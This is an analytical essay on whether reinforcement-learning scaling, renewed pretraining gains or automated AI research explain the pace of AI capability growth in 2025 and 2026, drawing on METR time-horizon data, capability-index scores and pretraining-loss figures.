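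Some of that gain came from longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and Epoch AI assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the improvement without extended thinking came from the training, and the additional improvement with it came from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about three from each. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so this estimate probably overstates the effect of the training.

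Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain. It had few models and had to guess which ones shared a base model. It also didn't adjust for improvements in pretraining methods, which probably makes the estimate too low. The gain also depended on the task. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. They did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken, but far better at mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

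### Higher scores from the same base

Data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 make it possible to hold pretraining roughly constant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, a base model's error in predicting text, does not depend on the RL stage. (Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.) If two models have the same loss, later training and longer thinking probably explain most of the difference in their abilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

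| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o, although by outside estimates it used 6 to 30 times as much pretraining compute. These figures strongly support the premise that RL was the better use of extra compute in 2024 and early 2025.

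The scores give less support to the idea that a large reserve would produce a jump. Of the 22 points, 15.5 came with o1, when RL was still small. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 came with only 6.5 more, and o3's better methods account for some of those. If every further tenfold increase added 6.5 points, Greenblatt's 30-fold reserve after o3 would add about 10 points. The frontier was gaining about 14 points a year on the ECI, so that would equal roughly eight months of progress. The two scales are close but not identical, with o3 scoring 149 on Anthropic's and 147 on Epoch AI's.

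Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first to offer extended thinking.

### Greenblatt's case that RL was already in the trend

In early 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. He explained in an August post for Redwood Research that a large RL scale-up could have brought time horizons of eight hours by then, but they had not reached that length. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. METR's record passed eight hours only in early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6.

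Greenblatt concluded that advances like RL scaling were already part of the trend. One objection was that capabilities would jump once companies had better tasks. He replied that companies would take the extra effort for these tasks from other work that was almost as useful.

Another objection was that companies had been botching their largest training runs and would progress quickly once they fixed the problems. Greenblatt thought the fixes could be equivalent to at most a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress, since a company that can't get a run to work can do one a quarter of the size. He also expected companies to keep making such mistakes, because by the time they master one scale they are already moving to the next.

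Others expected models to start making their own training tasks. Greenblatt agreed that this could speed up progress, but expected the effect to grow gradually, because models would help people make mediocre tasks long before they could make good ones on their own. He also doubted that the new proof-checking methods behind OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad would help much with software.

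Greenblatt doesn't specify how big an advance must be to break the trend. He counted perhaps two such breaks in 20 years, deep learning at scale and the scaling up of generative pretraining. One reader pointed out that both depended on hardware, since researchers first moved neural networks onto GPUs and then connected thousands of GPUs for long runs. Moving pretraining clusters to RL is a comparable change, so Greenblatt's examples don't rule out a third break.

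He was right that there would be no sudden jump in 2025, but later data show that he underestimated the acceleration. In the METR figures available in early 2026, the doubling time for recent models was about 3.5 months, half that of the older trend.

### The slowdown expected in 2026

If RL gave progress a one-time boost, as Nesov claims, then after parity the doubling time should return to about seven months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and gave seven months as the original estimate. By late 2026, xAI had by its own account been at parity for more than a year, and Todd believed that RL already used most training compute.

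*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The doubling time had not returned to seven months as had been expected.

The longest time horizon for a public model was 27 hours. It was about five hours at the beginning of the year, so doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 14 hours by 20 November, and METR's earlier 131-day doubling pace would have brought it to about 28. But the measured pace depends heavily on the starting point. From Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every eight months, as Nesov's claim predicts.

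Opus 4.6 is a poor starting point because its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that METR's older tasks had become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. A trend fitted to many models is better evidence than two points from different sets of tasks, but it responds slowly to change, so it could miss a slowdown that began in the last few months.

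Two independent analyses examined how reliable the trend is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

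*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of frontier models rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to about an hour in March 2025, so they crossed most of the easy range in those years.

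This could help explain why the trend steepened in early 2024, several months before o1-preview. It also makes the later record more impressive, because each doubling in 2025 and 2026 required a bigger improvement than most earlier doublings.

METR's stricter measure, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, gave some support to the slowdown prediction. Early in 2026, one forum commenter thought it showed stagnation after GPT-4, fast growth up to o3, and then a return to the older slope at a higher level, which is the path Nesov described. But the commenter was judging by eye from a plot that had few models after o3.

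### Renewed gains from pretraining

Progress may have stayed fast in 2026 because something else replaced RL's contribution, with pretraining the leading candidate. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's base models began falling about seven times faster in February 2026. Their estimate uses 13 models, and the factor ranges from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

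Before that change, OpenAI made rapid progress with little help from pretraining. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December, its best ECI score rose from 147 to 155, a pace of about 12 points a year. Don't Worry About the Vase says pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, which conflicts with Nesov's guess that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex share a base model. If that date is right, there are fewer versions on which to test whether RL's gains were shrinking.

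Capabilities apparently did not accelerate, as they should have if pretraining suddenly improved much faster and everything else stayed the same. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December note by METR researchers, who found no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own capability index.

One explanation is that RL's contribution shrank as pretraining's grew. The prediction of a slowdown would then be right about RL but wrong about overall progress, and Greenblatt's view of the trend as a series of advances would fit well. The METR researchers hypothesize that before 2026, OpenAI's models improved mainly in how well they used additional output tokens, and that afterwards the improvement came mainly from better base models. Both indexes let models use many tokens, so both kinds of progress raise the scores.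 This hypothesis is compatible with a declining contribution from RL.

If gw is right, the pretraining gains that helped drive progress in 2026 may have come from a reserve of idle capacity. gw cites a statement by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of research. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough to train a larger model on existing hardware.

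Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. More compute may not be the reason. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many far less. If that figure includes RL, Anthropic reached the frontier with much less RL compute than xAI probably used on Grok 4, and its RL runs were still smaller than the largest training runs. Its RL compute may therefore have had room to keep growing quickly in 2026, which would make fast progress at Anthropic compatible with a slowdown after convergence.

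### Automated research or a late RL boost

AI systems that do AI research are another possible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that several causes may have started the faster pace, but that automated research is now probably the main reason it continues. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

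nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with entries from late 2026, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same RL boost, about a year later. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, likewise suspects a temporary acceleration from expensive methods that started at very low levels of spending, and notes that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers.

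That timing rules out automated research as the cause of the 2024 acceleration, but not of the later one. The causes may also overlap. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks RL let the same research effort produce more progress, but also accepts that AI now contributes a lot of research labour. If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's steady pace in 2026 combines a boost that was ending at OpenAI with one that had only recently begun at Anthropic. A slowdown could still come once Anthropic's boost runs out.

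### How much to credit to reallocated compute

Even where more RL compute clearly helped, not all of it came from pretraining. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI increased RL compute about tenfold but also doubled its cluster. On a log-linear curve, a doubling provides about 30% of the benefit of a tenfold increase, so reallocation can account for at most about 70% of the gain from the added RL compute. Better methods and tasks may also explain part of the model's improvement.

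Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that longer thinking also explains some of the gains, but probably not most of them. One reader proposed comparing how fast inference costs on METR's tasks are growing with how fast time horizons are growing. A person's pay for a task also rises with its length, so models become more expensive relative to people only if their costs grow faster than their time horizons. This comparison would show whether the gains are affordable, but it couldn't separate RL's effect from that of longer thinking, because RL taught the models to use more tokens well.

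The measured gains are also mostly in work that a program can check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

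Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found the gap in everyday research work too, by comparing estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times longer than those observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. Real tasks are messier and the companies measure them differently, so the ratios don't show that METR's measurements are wrong. But given these ratios, we can't assume that a doubling on METR's tasks, whatever its cause, doubles the length of research work a company can hand over to AI.
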